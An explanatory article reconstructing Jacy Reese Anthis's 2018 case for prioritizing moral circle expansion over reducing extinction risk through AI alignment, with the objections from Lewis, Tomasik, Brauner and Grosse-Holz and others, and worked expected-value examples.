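# Jacy Reese Anthis's case for prioritizing moral circle expansion over AI alignment

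## The 2018 argument and its terms

Jacy Reese Anthis is a researcher in machine learning and human-AI interaction, and a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, an American think tank. On 20 February 2018, then publishing as Jacy Reese, he posted an essay comparing two ways to improve the far future. The first was widening humanity's moral concern to include beings that people now mostly ignore. The second was AI alignment, by which he meant making it more likely that a general AI behaves as its designers want. Most supporters of alignment saw it as a way to prevent human extinction. Anthis favoured widening moral concern, though he said he was quite uncertain.

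Anthis wrote for effective altruists, people who try to help others as much as possible, using evidence and argument to decide how. The Sentience Institute belongs to the same movement. *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) sets out the founders' hope for a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their species or "substrate", the material a mind runs on. So the founders were considering digital minds from the start, although they began with farmed animals.

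Many of the most involved effective altruists put AI first at the time, and their reasoning started from the number of people who might one day live. Benjamin Todd (2017), in *The case for reducing existential risks*, argued that nuclear war, pandemics or AI could prevent all future generations from existing, and that preventing such disasters is therefore the most important thing people can do. AI stood out because many experts thought machines might surpass human abilities within the century, while hardly anyone worked on the danger. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for this work at well under $10 million a year.

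This was never the view of the whole movement. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, global poverty was still the most popular single cause. AI was more popular among more involved respondents, including members of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where Anthis posted. The survey report mentioned moral circle expansion only as an example of a long-term priority that didn't fit neatly into the usual category.

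Gregory Lewis, another effective altruist, gave the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis's essay appear on the Forum. He decided to do so before Anthis had written it, commented on the draft, and then argued against the published version. His first objection was that the moral circle of an AI's designers would rarely determine the outcome. The title later changed "for clarity", and two versions are now in circulation. The shorter one compares moral circle expansion with AI alignment, while the longer one compares it with reducing extinction risk through AI alignment.

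Anthis (2018) describes *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk* as mostly a collection of existing arguments, together with his own views on them, which he calls "mostly intuitions". He writes that he would have little objection to a reader who considered every point and leaned towards alignment on each.

### Moral circles and kinds of risk

A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society considers to any degree. Someone who will pay slightly more for eggs from uncaged hens includes hens in their circle but gives them only a little consideration. Moral circle expansion means giving more moral consideration to beings who had less than full consideration, and the term also refers to the strategy of bringing this about. Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez gave a formal definition in a 2021 paper in the journal *Futures*. In *Moral Circle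 Expansion*, Anthis (2021) called that paper foundational for the Institute's research. The beings at issue are sentient, meaning they can have positive and negative experiences. They include animals and might one day include digital minds, which are possible sentient beings that run on computers.

The circle is a simplification because moral concern has several dimensions, as Michael Aird points out in a draft research proposal about the Institute's strategy. If one person cares about distant strangers but not pigs, and another cares about pigs but not distant strangers, it isn't clear whose circle is larger.

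Values spreading is any effort to change people's values for the sake of the far future. Moral circle expansion is one kind, and persuading people that the universe should hold as much happiness as possible would be another.

Anthis also distinguishes two kinds of risk to the far future. One is population risk, the risk that fewer morally relevant beings will exist. Todd gives the standard example in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only the people alive now, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards, because civilization recovers after the first war.

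A quality risk is a risk that the beings who exist will have worse lives. For example, a spacefaring civilization could mine asteroids with sentient programs, and nobody might ask whether the work hurts them because they have no faces and make no sounds. No one has gone extinct in this scenario, and the population may be enormous, but many of its members live badly. An s-risk is an extreme quality risk, in which suffering would far exceed all suffering on Earth so far. An example would be rival powers across a galaxy creating and torturing vast numbers of digital minds to threaten one another.

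### Three tests for comparing causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes scale as how many individuals a problem affects, how severely and for how long. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, which matters because early workers can take the easiest opportunities. The three criteria are meant to help identify where one more person or dollar would do the most good.

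Anthis considers the two causes roughly equal in scale, though he notes a small difference. If the best possible future has a value of +1, the worst −1, and an empty universe 0, then preventing extinction can move the outcome from 0 to +1 at most, while changing values could in principle move it from −1 to +1, twice as far. He puts little weight on this because comparisons between causes often involve differences of ten or a thousand times. He gives alignment a slight lead on tractability, but thinks moral circle expansion wins on neglectedness.

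### The argument in premises

His essay runs through considerations under headings and never lays out a formal proof. Put as premises, the case is this:

1. Most of the beings who matter morally may live in the far future, and people today can affect how that future goes.
2. That future is not very good in expectation, so making survival likelier gains less than effective altruists tend to assume.
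3. How those future beings fare depends on whether the powerful give them moral consideration.
4. Work today can widen that consideration, and the effect can last.
5. So few people do this work that its neglectedness outweighs alignment's advantage in tractability.

Anthis "tentatively" concludes that people who want to improve the far future should prioritize moral circle expansion over reducing extinction risk through alignment.

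Supporters of alignment accept the first premise too. Todd uses deliberately simple figures, one generation per century for 100 million years, to arrive at a million future generations. But as Anthis notes, the usual case for preventing extinction depends on a further moral claim, that bringing new beings into existence can be a good comparable to helping those who already exist. Philosophers dispute this claim. Someone who rejects it has much less reason to worry about population risks but can still care how badly off any future beings will be, and so is closer to Anthis than to his opponents on this point.

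The second premise lowers the value of preventing extinction relative to improving the future. Let *p* be the probability that civilization survives and *v* the average value of the future if it does, so that the expected value is *p* × *v*. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *v*, which is 1 if *v* is 100 units but only 0.02 if *v* is 2. If *v* were negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm. Raising *v* by one unit adds *p*, however good or bad the future was going to be. Preventing extinction is therefore worth much less even if the future is mildly good, and Anthis's overall guess is that the future's expected value is close to zero.

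So far the argument favours work on quality risks in general, and a reader could accept it and still prefer a kind other than moral circle expansion. Anthis mentions one, technical research meant to stop an unaligned AI from causing astronomical suffering, but sets it aside because he is unsure how tractable it is. The third premise turns the case for work on quality risks into a case for work on moral concern. Anthis is less confident about this step, arguing first for quality risks over population risks and then "more tentatively" for moral circle expansion in particular.

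The fourth premise must hold over a very long time. If attitudes drift back after a few generations, today's advocacy won't help the future beings it was meant to help. Anthis's answer relies on value lock-in, the point after which a civilization's governing values become very hard to change. The designers of a powerful AI might fix its values, or colony ships might leave too fast for later moral progress to catch up with them. Attitudes at that point would matter a great deal, and advocates would have to change them before then.

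In his reconstruction of the Institute's reasoning, Aird makes lock-in a separate premise, which supplies the urgency. He also adds a premise that is not in the list above, that concern for farm animals, or an end to factory farming, makes it likelier that future moral circles will include all sentient beings. The Institute's early focus on farmed animals depends on this premise. The 2018 conclusion could hold without it, since advocates might argue directly for moral concern for digital minds. Aird found all of his premises plausible but quite speculative.

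Anthis concedes most in the last premise, which weighs tractability against neglectedness. He guesses that technical research is generally easier than changing a society's attitudes, and he calls this the most compelling argument against his position. His case therefore depends on moral circle expansion being neglected enough to make up for being harder.

### Tomasik's earlier version

Much of this reasoning goes back to Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (April 2013), he argued that promoting an uncommon value can be more important than reducing extinction risk because so few people promote it. His example was utilitronium, also called hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible.

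Suppose *N* people compete to shape the future and *U* of them want utilitronium. Let *P* be the chance that humans colonize space. For someone who wants utilitronium, a universe full of it is worth 1 and any other future is worth roughly 0, so the expected value is *P* × *U*/*N*. If one project would raise *P* by *x* percent and another would raise *U* by *y* percent, the one with the larger percentage increase adds more expected value. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organization would be lucky to achieve a 0.1 percent gain by working against extinction, but might well increase a tiny group of supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent.

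The result depends on the group being tiny. If it already has 50 million supporters, 50,000 converts increase it by only 0.1 percent, and values spreading loses its advantage. The result also weakens if ordinary futures have some value. Tomasik tried a case in which one person in 100,000 wants utilitronium and an ordinary future is worth a ten-thousandth as much as the ideal one. The same percentage improvement from survival work is then worth eleven times as much as before. If survival work achieves 0.1 percent, values spreading has to achieve more than 1.1 percent to do more good. For a group of 5,000 supporters, that means 56 new ones, which seems possible.

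All these percentages are guesses, and Tomasik identifies a larger gap in a footnote. *U*/*N* stands for the share of supporters in the far future, while a campaign changes the share today. He thought some of that change would carry over into the far future, and Anthis assumes the same in his fourth premise.

Anthis took over the idea that almost everyone already wants to avoid extinction, whereas few people stand up for beings outside the circle. He changed the stakes, however. In Tomasik's algebra a future with the wrong values is a wasted opportunity worth about nothing; for Anthis it may be full of suffering and worth less than nothing. (Tomasik shared the worry, and had mixed feelings about preventing extinction for that reason, but kept it out of the calculation.)

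People had argued against the idea well before 2018. In *On values spreading*, Michael Dickens (2015) concluded that reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value. He had earlier agreed with the opposite view and given his whole 2014 donation budget to The Humane League, an animal charity. Tomasik himself partly changed his mind after objections from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He came to think that pushing one's own values against everyone else's wastes effort that could go into compromise, though he still defended using argument to help people work out what they really care about.

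### Alignment without survival, survival without alignment

Anthis distinguishes aligning AI from preventing extinction, and calls this "an important qualification for the whole post". He treats the two together for most of the essay because most effective altruists who worked on alignment feared something like extinction. Their textbook case was an AI that tries to fill the universe with paperclips and has no use for humans.

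An unaligned AI would not necessarily leave the universe empty. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might create a huge sentient workforce to run its factories. An aligned AI might not produce anything good either, because alignment in this sense only means that the system does what its designers want. If they care nothing for digital minds, the system will disregard those minds too. In principle it could even cause extinction, if its designers thought that no civilization was worth having.

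Two questions are therefore in play: whether the AI is aligned, and how wide a moral circle its designers have.

| | Wide moral circle | Narrow moral circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI** | The AI acts for people who care about all sentient beings. Both strategies aim to bring the world here. | The AI acts for people who ignore many sentient beings, and those beings may suffer in vast numbers. Moral circle expansion tries to move the world from here to the cell on the left. |
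| **Unaligned AI** | The designers meant well, but the AI pursues something else. Alignment tries to move the world from here to the cell above. | The designers' values are narrow and the AI does not follow them anyway. Alignment would move the world to the cell above; wider concern alone would change little. |

Widening the moral circle matters mostly in the top row, where the AI is aligned. Anthis accepts that it might make no difference to an AI that makes paperclips because of a programming error. In the right-hand column, alignment replaces an AI that ignores its designers' narrow values with one that acts on them. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the unaligned AI would have done. If it would have left an empty universe, alignment is an improvement only if a civilization with a narrow moral circle is better than nothing.

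Anthis says that a fuller treatment of these cases would have made the post much longer without changing many of its conclusions. That is true of neglectedness, which doesn't depend on what an unaligned AI would do. It is less true of scale. If an unaligned AI could fill the universe with suffering workers, then alignment can also make the difference between a terrible future and an excellent one, and the twofold advantage in range that he found for moral circle expansion disappears. He acknowledges this when he discusses scale, which is another reason he gives scale so little weight.

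## How good the long-term future can be expected to be

Anthis's second premise is that the future isn't very good in expectation. In 2018 he put its expected value close to zero and called the opposite view a "tragically unexamined assumption" among effective altruists. He had in mind something like a good chance of a wonderful future offset by a smaller chance of a terrible one, rather than a dull future.

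Philosophers had also left the question open. At the end of the last book published in his lifetime, Derek Parfit asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards yes, but Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls his discussion brief and inconclusive.

### Why Anthis expects so little

Anthis sees a "significant" chance that the moral circle never grows to include all sentient beings. In a footnote he guesses 5–30% and says he isn't prepared to justify the figure. He worries most about small or strange minds, such as the asteroid-mining program. Owners who are kind to elephants could still spend nothing on the program's welfare because it never occurs to them that it has any.

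He also expects powerful beings to have reasons for creating weaker ones. They might want workers, subjects for experiments, creatures to hunt on safari, or victims to torture when a rival ignores a threat. Stronger beings have exploited weaker ones throughout history, and he sees little reason for that to stop. Suffering could even be useful to the exploiter, because punishment may motivate better than reward. He bases this on evolution on Earth, but admits it could be a quirk of evolved animals that designed minds needn't share.

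The usual reply is that technology will make such uses pointless. Anthis agrees about factory farming, which he doesn't expect to last into the far future because raising animals is an inefficient way to make meat. He is less sure about more efficient systems, or about cases where power over another being is itself the attraction. One reader of his essay pointed out that people who understand their algorithms well can build a simpler version of the asteroid miner that is less likely to feel anything. If they learn to copy human brains into software before they have that understanding, the miner may be a copy of somebody's mind.

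Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, doubt that even animals will benefit from progress. Industrial farming methods spread from land animals to fish, and producers are now applying them to invertebrates. Future breeders might edit animals' genes to reduce pain, and if an edit failed, the animals could suffer badly without anyone noticing. Horta and Rozas also think that relying on moral progress is self-defeating, because it depends on people promoting concern for animals and may never come if everyone leaves that to the future.

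It is unclear how much we can infer about the far future from today's farms. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) treats them as evidence both for and against expecting a good future. Farmers don't set out to make animals suffer, which suggests that people mostly intend good things and harm is a side effect. But people could end factory farming and choose not to, which suggests that good intentions don't protect beings who have no power.

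Like the optimists, Anthis thinks the moral circle has expanded in the past and will probably continue to expand. He also agrees that technology tends to remove waste, and that people are more likely to create great happiness on purpose than great suffering. He weighs happiness against suffering about as they do. But he worries about the size of the bad outcomes, even if they are unlikely.

### Hedonium and dolorium

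Dolorium is matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible, the opposite of hedonium. Anthis thinks that 100 joules spent on dolorium would do far more harm than the same energy spent on hedonium would do good. He points out that wild animals seem to experience more suffering than enjoyment, and that destroying things is generally easier than creating them. He also tried to imagine a planet optimized for each, and the dolorium planet seemed worse than the hedonium planet seemed good.

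In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggested that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, but noted that the same pressure wouldn't act on designed minds. The experience of animals is therefore thin evidence about minds that nobody has built.

Anthis's main explanation for why anyone would make dolorium is that it could serve as a threat. He expects threats to be more common than promises because harm is easier to carry out. However, a successful threat produces no dolorium, because the victim gives in, while someone who promises hedonium has to produce it if the other side complies.

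Two readers of his essay raised a broader objection. They argued that ordinary work and recreation would produce little happiness or suffering compared with matter designed only to produce happiness (hedonium) or suffering (dolorium), so the total should be positive if hedonium is more likely, as Anthis believes it is. He replied that he would probably call the future at least moderately good if he were convinced that hedonium and dolorium dominate the total and that hedonium is as good as dolorium is bad.

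Brauner and Grosse-Holz developed the objection in detail by comparing what future agents will want with what we would want after ideal reflection. Future agents might share our values, hold opposite ones, or care about things that leave us indifferent. Because there are so many possible preferences, values that drift are much more likely to become irrelevant to ours than exactly opposite. Deliberate effort should therefore produce more good than harm. Its side effects could still be terrible, but a little benevolence might outweigh them if hedonium produces much more welfare per unit of resources than minds used for work lose.

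Suppose, for example, that a civilization has 1,000 units of resources. It spends 10 on hedonium, worth +1,000 each, and 990 on sentient workers, worth −5 each. The total is 10,000 − 4,950 = +5,050, although almost everything went to miserable workers. If one unit goes to dolorium instead of workers, and dolorium is worth −1,000 per unit, the total is still +4,055. If dolorium is ten times worse, the total falls to −4,945. The argument from deliberate hedonium is therefore strong if Anthis is wrong about energy, but it can fail if he is right.

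Their extrapolation from the present gave a less clear result. A future in which today's civilization spread through space had positive value when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, but negative value when they used the square root of that number. The square root gives relatively more weight to the suffering of small wild animals, because a brain with a million times as many neurons counts only a thousand times as much, rather than a million times.

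It may not even make sense to add up the welfare of such different minds. Suppose designers give an asteroid miner a fixed set of rocks to collect. They can award it +1 for each rock it collects or −1 for each rock it misses. Both schemes rank its possible actions in the same order, so it should behave the same way under either. Yet its life looks like one of rewards under the first scheme and punishments under the second. It also isn't obvious whether a thousand identical copies of a program have a thousand experiences or one. Anthis accepts that there is no natural unit of welfare and that the value of some futures depends on where one sets the zero point. This weakens confident optimism as much as it weakens his own estimate.

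### A 99% chance of utopia

Anthis and Paez approached the question in their 2021 paper through a thought experiment about whether you should create a new world. If you create it, there is a 99% chance that everyone in it lives better than the happiest human ever has, and a 1% chance that everyone lives worse than the most miserable human ever has, in a state they compare to being constantly burned alive.

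Suppose creating a world has a 99% chance of producing utopia, worth +*V*, and a 1% chance of producing dystopia, which contains as much suffering as utopia contains happiness. If you weight suffering *w* times as heavily as happiness, the expected value is 0.99*V* − 0.01*wV*, which is positive only if *w* is below 99. In general, if the chance of dystopia is *p*, creating the world is worthwhile only when *w* is below (1 − *p*)/*p*.

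| Chance of dystopia | Create the world only if suffering counts less than |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times as much as happiness |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 1% | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times |
| 0.01% | 9,999 times |

To help readers find their own *w*, Anthis and Paez ask how many days of bliss would make up for one day of constant torture. Someone who wouldn't accept even 100 days should probably refuse to create the world, and someone who thinks only suffering matters should refuse at any risk above zero.

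They add that even people who give happiness and suffering equal weight should allow for being mistaken. Suppose you are 90% confident that *w* is 1 and 10% confident that it is 2,000. The average is about 201, so you should refuse, even though you think the view that changed the answer is probably false. This calculation requires the rival moral views to share a common scale, as the paper states. The calculation also gives extreme views a lot of influence.

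The vivid descriptions may also make people more likely to refuse, since most people can imagine burning more easily than a happiness nobody has felt. Anthis and Paez reply that unimaginable suffering is at least as likely as unimaginable happiness.

The experiment shows why someone might turn down very good odds, but its 1% is stipulated, so it gives no evidence about the real odds. The top two rows of the table use the ends of Anthis's 5–30% guess, which is about whether the moral circle stops short. A civilization could overlook some minds and still be good on the whole. But even if stopping short always led to the worst future and full expansion always led to the best, the expected value with equal weights would still be +0.9*V* at 5% and +0.4*V* at 30%. To get near zero, Anthis needs the bad futures to be much bigger than the good ones, or the good ones to fall well short of the best.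 His claim about dolorium therefore matters more to the second premise than his estimate for the moral circle.

Real efforts to secure the future involve a similar gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that anyone trying to bring about a long, happy future may manage only to make it long, so their efforts also raise the chance of a long, miserable one.

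### Leaving the decision to later generations

80,000 Hours argued that even people who doubt the future will be good should want civilization to survive, because later generations will have more time to study whether it should grow, shrink or stay the same size. Extinction would remove that choice. The benefit of keeping it open is called option value.

Anthis objected that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones. He wrote that it makes sense for effective altruists to keep their career options open because they tend to do good things with their careers, but nobody knows whether the same will be true of whoever runs a future civilization. Assuming that they will choose well presupposes the optimism that the argument was meant to support. Anthis also noted that survival can remove the option of extinction, since ending a civilization may be difficult or impossible once it has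 spread beyond its own solar system. Even so, he granted that survival leaves more options open overall than extinction does.

Anthis goes too far when he calls the argument for option value circular, because it doesn't have to assume that the future is good on average. Suppose half of all surviving futures are worth +1 and half −1, so that survival is worth 0 on average. Now suppose that people heading for a bad future would recognize it and stop in time with probability *q*, and that stopping is worth 0. The average value of survival is then 0.5 − 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5*q*, which is positive for any *q* above zero.

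Anthis has a stronger case that option value is small. At a *q* of 10%, it adds only 0.05, and *q* is likely to be lowest where it matters most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that option value is small, even though they favour reducing extinction risk. To hold back from space for moral reasons, future agents would need good values, a good understanding of the consequences, and enough coordination to stop any group from setting off alone. Such agents would probably have colonized space fairly decently anyway, while indifferent or malicious ones wouldn't hold back. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, option value came to 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9. A section of a master's thesis, *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, reaches the same conclusion.

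Anthis allows two exceptions. If most extinction risk falls in the next few years, the people who avert it may still be around to influence what happens next. If the main threat to the future's quality comes from outside humanity, such as from aliens, human judgement could be sound even in a bad future.

### How much is at stake

Changing values could make up to twice as much difference as preventing extinction (2*V* versus *V*), but Anthis gives this gap little weight. The gap is small, and it depends on how broadly each cause is defined. A narrower cause has less at stake but may be easier to make progress on. The figures also assume complete success, so they are of little use in estimating what a donor's next dollar would achieve.

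However, his view of dolorium implies a larger gap. If the best future is worth +*V* and the worst −*kV*, changing values can make a difference of up to (1 + *k*)*V*. If *k* is 10, that is eleven times the value of the best future. Someone who accepts his claim about energy has more reason to care about scale than he suggests.

All of this treats extinction as worth zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humanity went extinct, another species, extraterrestrials or a misaligned AI might colonize the universe instead. Suppose a pessimist values human colonization at −10 and colonization by others at −20. Even this pessimist should want humanity to survive if the probability that others would colonize the universe in our place is above one half.

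The comparison is harder when the alternative is an unaligned AI. Anthis cites a speculative analysis by Tomasik that weakly suggests an aligned AI would bring more suffering than an unaligned one. That would count against alignment for someone who cares only about suffering, but others would also have to consider that an aligned AI might bring much more happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would favour a future shaped by human values over one shaped by an AI's arbitrary goals. Anthis calls the matter "extremely unclear".

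### Positive or highly positive

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count the side benefits of preventing extinction. Work against pandemics or nuclear war also reduces the risk of smaller catastrophes, after which civilization might recover with worse values. They estimate that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. Work on misaligned AI doesn't have this added benefit, because they think misaligned AI is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a partial collapse. Overall, they judge efforts to prevent extinction to be positive on many moral views and extremely valuable on some.

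Anthis thought they had left out too many considerations, and said the same of a chapter in a forthcoming book by the philosopher William MacAskill. His own 2022 essay lists arguments on both sides and invites readers to score them. When he combined his scores and other people's in various ways, the total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. He advises readers to be very skeptical of these percentages, which show how often each result came up across the different ways of combining the guesses, not how likely each future is.

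The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The second premise requires only that the future not be *highly* positive, so it holds even if the future is mildly good. In an exchange with Anthis, one of the two people who wrote the 2018 article said that moral circle expansion might well be more promising than reducing extinction risk, even if reducing that risk does good. A participant in the Forum's *Discussion Thread* for its Existential Choices Debate Week thought the value of survival was positive "but not robustly so".

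The premise is therefore reasonable, but nobody has established it. Readers have good grounds for rejecting it if they expect hedonium to dominate and to be about as good as dolorium is bad. Those who give suffering much more weight than happiness should accept it, and may conclude that survival is bad.

### Bias

Since so much rests on intuition, Anthis asked what might distort it, and listed traits that could draw people towards AI alignment. These people might eat meat and so think less of animals' minds, or share the common bias of speciesism, giving a being less consideration because of its species. They might like technical puzzles, enjoy the idea of saving the world, or follow the leaders of their movement. Happy people with little experience of extreme suffering might find it hard to take terrible futures seriously.

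Anthis also listed traits that might bias people towards moral circle expansion, such as being vegan, having friends in animal advocacy, preferring social projects to technical ones, or having a gloomy temperament. He wrote that the biases towards alignment applied more to him, and he thought they were also stronger among effective altruists generally. He had originally favoured alignment, and changed his mind after considering his own speciesism and his wish to agree with his friends.

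One reader complained that the list made assumptions about people who work on alignment. Another found the discussion useful but expected some to call it ad hominem. Anthis had already warned that such discussions easily turn personal. The mirror list makes his treatment fairer, but neither list measures how strong any of these influences is. The lists give both sides a reason to be less confident, but little reason to shift toward either view.

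Anthis later wrote that the arguments deserve more attention than the biases. He also noted that it is hard to tell what counts as bias here. Evolution may have made people care about suffering more than they should, in which case pessimists should correct for this, or their reaction may be accurate because suffering really is more common and more intense than happiness.

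## Whether wider moral concern would change what advanced AI does

If the future may go badly, there is reason to try to improve it. Anthis's argument for doing so by widening moral circles also needs its third premise, that the fate of future beings depends on whether the powerful give them moral consideration. In a future shaped by AI, today's attitudes matter only if they influence what AI systems do. Gregory Lewis, whose donation supported the essay, doubted that those attitudes would make much difference.

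### Lewis's objection

In his comment on *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, Lewis considered futures in which AI leads to vast suffering and thought that wider moral concern among the designers would seldom have prevented it. In his view, such concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. Designers who care nothing for animals might still build a system that learns values well and could avoid repeating their mistake. Designers who care about every sentient being might still be selfish or unreflective, or have naive views about cooperation. Even designers with no moral faults could be caught in an arms race or get the engineering wrong.

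Lewis agreed that a less speciesist designer makes for a better AI, other things being equal. But he thought that ranking efforts to make designers less speciesist alongside AI safety research implied a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception". The phrase refers to the Catholic teaching that Mary was conceived without original sin. In Lewis's version, only people free from sin can create an AI that won't err in some morally important way. That is implausible, since people with mistaken views can still invent good methods for finding mistakes.

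*Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* gives an example of how wide moral concern can be insufficient for a good outcome. Religious fundamentalists who want to impose their morality on everyone arguably have large moral circles, but they could still build a world that most other people would find terrible.

However, few useful things are necessary or sufficient. Seat belts are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, and alignment isn't sufficient for a good outcome, since an aligned AI can serve people who ignore digital minds. The objection therefore depends on Lewis's judgement that wider concern would rarely be decisive, and he gave no figures for it.

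Anthis guessed, with little confidence, that moral circle expansion would matter in somewhat more futures than alignment would. Alignment research may achieve little if nobody builds a general AI, if AI develops slowly enough to make safety problems easy to fix, or if the builders have no interest in alignment. People in those futures would still have to decide how to treat other sentient beings. He also described futures that moral circle expansion wouldn't affect, such as a society whose members are all equally powerful and can represent their own interests.

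A good value-learning method might also learn a narrow moral circle. One reader of the essay pointed to *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI should satisfy human preferences. Animals would then count only as far as people care about them, so if most people care little about chickens, a system that learns human values perfectly will give chickens little weight. The public's attitudes would therefore matter as well as the designers'.

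The same reader doubted that developers would include animals' own preferences. Animals can't easily give the feedback that such a system learns from, and few researchers would risk letting the interests of mosquitoes outweigh those of humans. By contrast, if developers planned an AI that cared only about people in Western countries, the public would call it racist and the developers would probably abandon it.

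OpenAI's current guidance for its models resembles Russell's proposal in one respect. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026), models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by the company, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. A hen can't give instructions, so her interests influence the model through people who care about her, or through the company's separate aims of minimizing harm and showing care. This partly supports Anthis's case, because users' narrow moral circles could affect what the model does.

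### Whether reflection would correct the designers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on their current preferences. Such reflection might widen the moral circle without prior advocacy.

Ben West, who commented on the essay, struggled to see when advocacy would matter. If designers would accept the arguments for a wider circle on hearing them, an AI that worked out their considered views should reach the same conclusion. Advocacy would make a difference only if the designers didn't want to be persuaded and the AI respected that wish. West could imagine this with religion, where someone might want to keep believing the Bible even if arguments could convince them it was false, but he found it much less plausible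 for moral circles.

Anthis replied that the designers needn't oppose a wider moral circle. He thought it quite plausible that most of them, if asked whether their values were wrong about which beings deserve consideration, would say no. He also thought it very uncertain whether they would give an aligned AI values that led to a wide circle.

A commenter posting as William_S listed three things that would have to be true for moral circle expansion to be useful:

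- The designers would widen their moral circle if they heard the right arguments.
- They wouldn't arrive at those arguments on their own.
- They wouldn't design the AI to take account of arguments they had missed, or allow a period of reflection in which to consider them.

Anthis doubted that reflection would reliably produce a wide moral circle, because the starting values can still heavily influence the result. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann also notes that the values people endorse after reflection often depend on which values they encountered first and on the beliefs of people they respect.

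Brian Tomasik offered his disagreement with Yudkowsky as an example. They seem to share the same view of what consciousness is, and both have thought about it in depth, yet they disagree almost completely about how many beings count morally. Two people are a small sample, but the example is awkward for those who rely on reflection, because Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition.

Paul Christiano was more optimistic. He expected values to converge because the range of human values isn't very broad. Anthis pointed out that Christiano hadn't specifically discussed concern for all sentient beings, and that cooperation may encourage this concern less than it encourages other good values. People have practical reasons to respect those they bargain with, but a program that mines asteroids may have nothing to offer them.

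*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical* (2025) adds to this doubt. It suggests that moral circles have widened mainly because people weighed practical benefits and drawbacks, and that principled altruism had only a modest influence. If that is right, more reflection may not help beings who are useless as partners, and advocates' appeals to principle may have only a modest effect.

William_S thought that any reflection process that failed to produce a wide moral circle had a serious bug, and that people should fix the process instead of campaigning beforehand. A better process could also catch philosophical mistakes unrelated to moral circles. Another commenter answered that no process is completely neutral. A process that is free to reach any conclusion may reach one that the people who started it find abhorrent, and if they prevent that, they protect some of their original values from reflection.

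Improving the process seems like the better choice where it is possible, because it corrects more kinds of error. But someone has to recognize that excluding digital minds is an error, and designers with narrow moral circles may not. The two projects therefore overlap more than either side suggested.

### Whether a minority is enough

Another objection is that if advanced technology makes it easier for people to strike deals, as one commenter expected, the outcome might be reasonably good whether 10% or 100% of people have wide moral circles. Suppose 10% of people care about digital minds and the rest are indifferent. The majority could agree not to harm those minds in return for something it wants.

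*Moral Trade* describes a small deal of this kind. Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the change just to help the other's cause, but both are pleased with the result.

Whether a minority can protect digital minds this way depends on the price. Suppose a mining company earns 100 units a year using sentient programs and would earn 98 using programs that can't suffer. A concerned minority with 10 units to spend can cover the difference. If the programs that can't suffer would earn only 70, the minority can't cover the 30 units the company would lose by switching.

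Tomasik made the same point more generally, replying that the difference between 10% and 100% support could be substantial, depending on how many resources the minority's demands would take and how strongly it feels about them. For stranger beings, he thought the difference between 1% and 10% might matter too. In the example, a minority with only 1 unit couldn't bring about even the change that takes few units.

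Moral concern can also make the minority a target for extortion, because the threats of torture that worried Anthis work only against people who care about the victims.

Baumann also thinks a little concern may bring much of the benefit, but he treats this as a reason for advocacy. Society cares fairly little about farmed animals, yet it has adopted basic welfare laws and stunning before slaughter, and he thinks these measures prevent much of the suffering the animals would otherwise endure. If persuading a small minority achieves this much, advocates don't need to change all of society. He adds that the concern has to be consistent, because many people care about dogs and cats but do nothing for farmed animals, and the same could happen with digital minds.

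The objection therefore weakens the case for persuading everyone, but not for persuading the first tenth of people. Early converts could still make a large difference if hardly anyone cares about a particular kind of digital mind.

### How often advocacy could matter

Wider concern among designers would be decisive only if all these conditions held. The figures below are illustrative, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

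| Condition | Sceptical guess | Sympathetic guess |
|---|---|---|
| Designers succeed in aligning the AI | 50% | 80% |
| Good arguments could widen their moral circle | 50% | 80% |
| They wouldn't widen it without advocacy | 30% | 60% |
| No reflection process would correct them | 30% | 50% |
| Trade with a concerned minority wouldn't solve the problem | 30% | 80% |
| **All five** | **0.7%** | **15%** |

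The two results differ by a factor of more than twenty, although none of the guesses is extreme. Anthis's estimate of a 5–30% chance that the moral circle will stop short is consistent with both columns, so it doesn't settle which result is right. Multiplying the chance that designers wouldn't widen their circle without advocacy by the chance that no reflection process would correct them gives 9% in the sceptical column and 30% in the sympathetic one.

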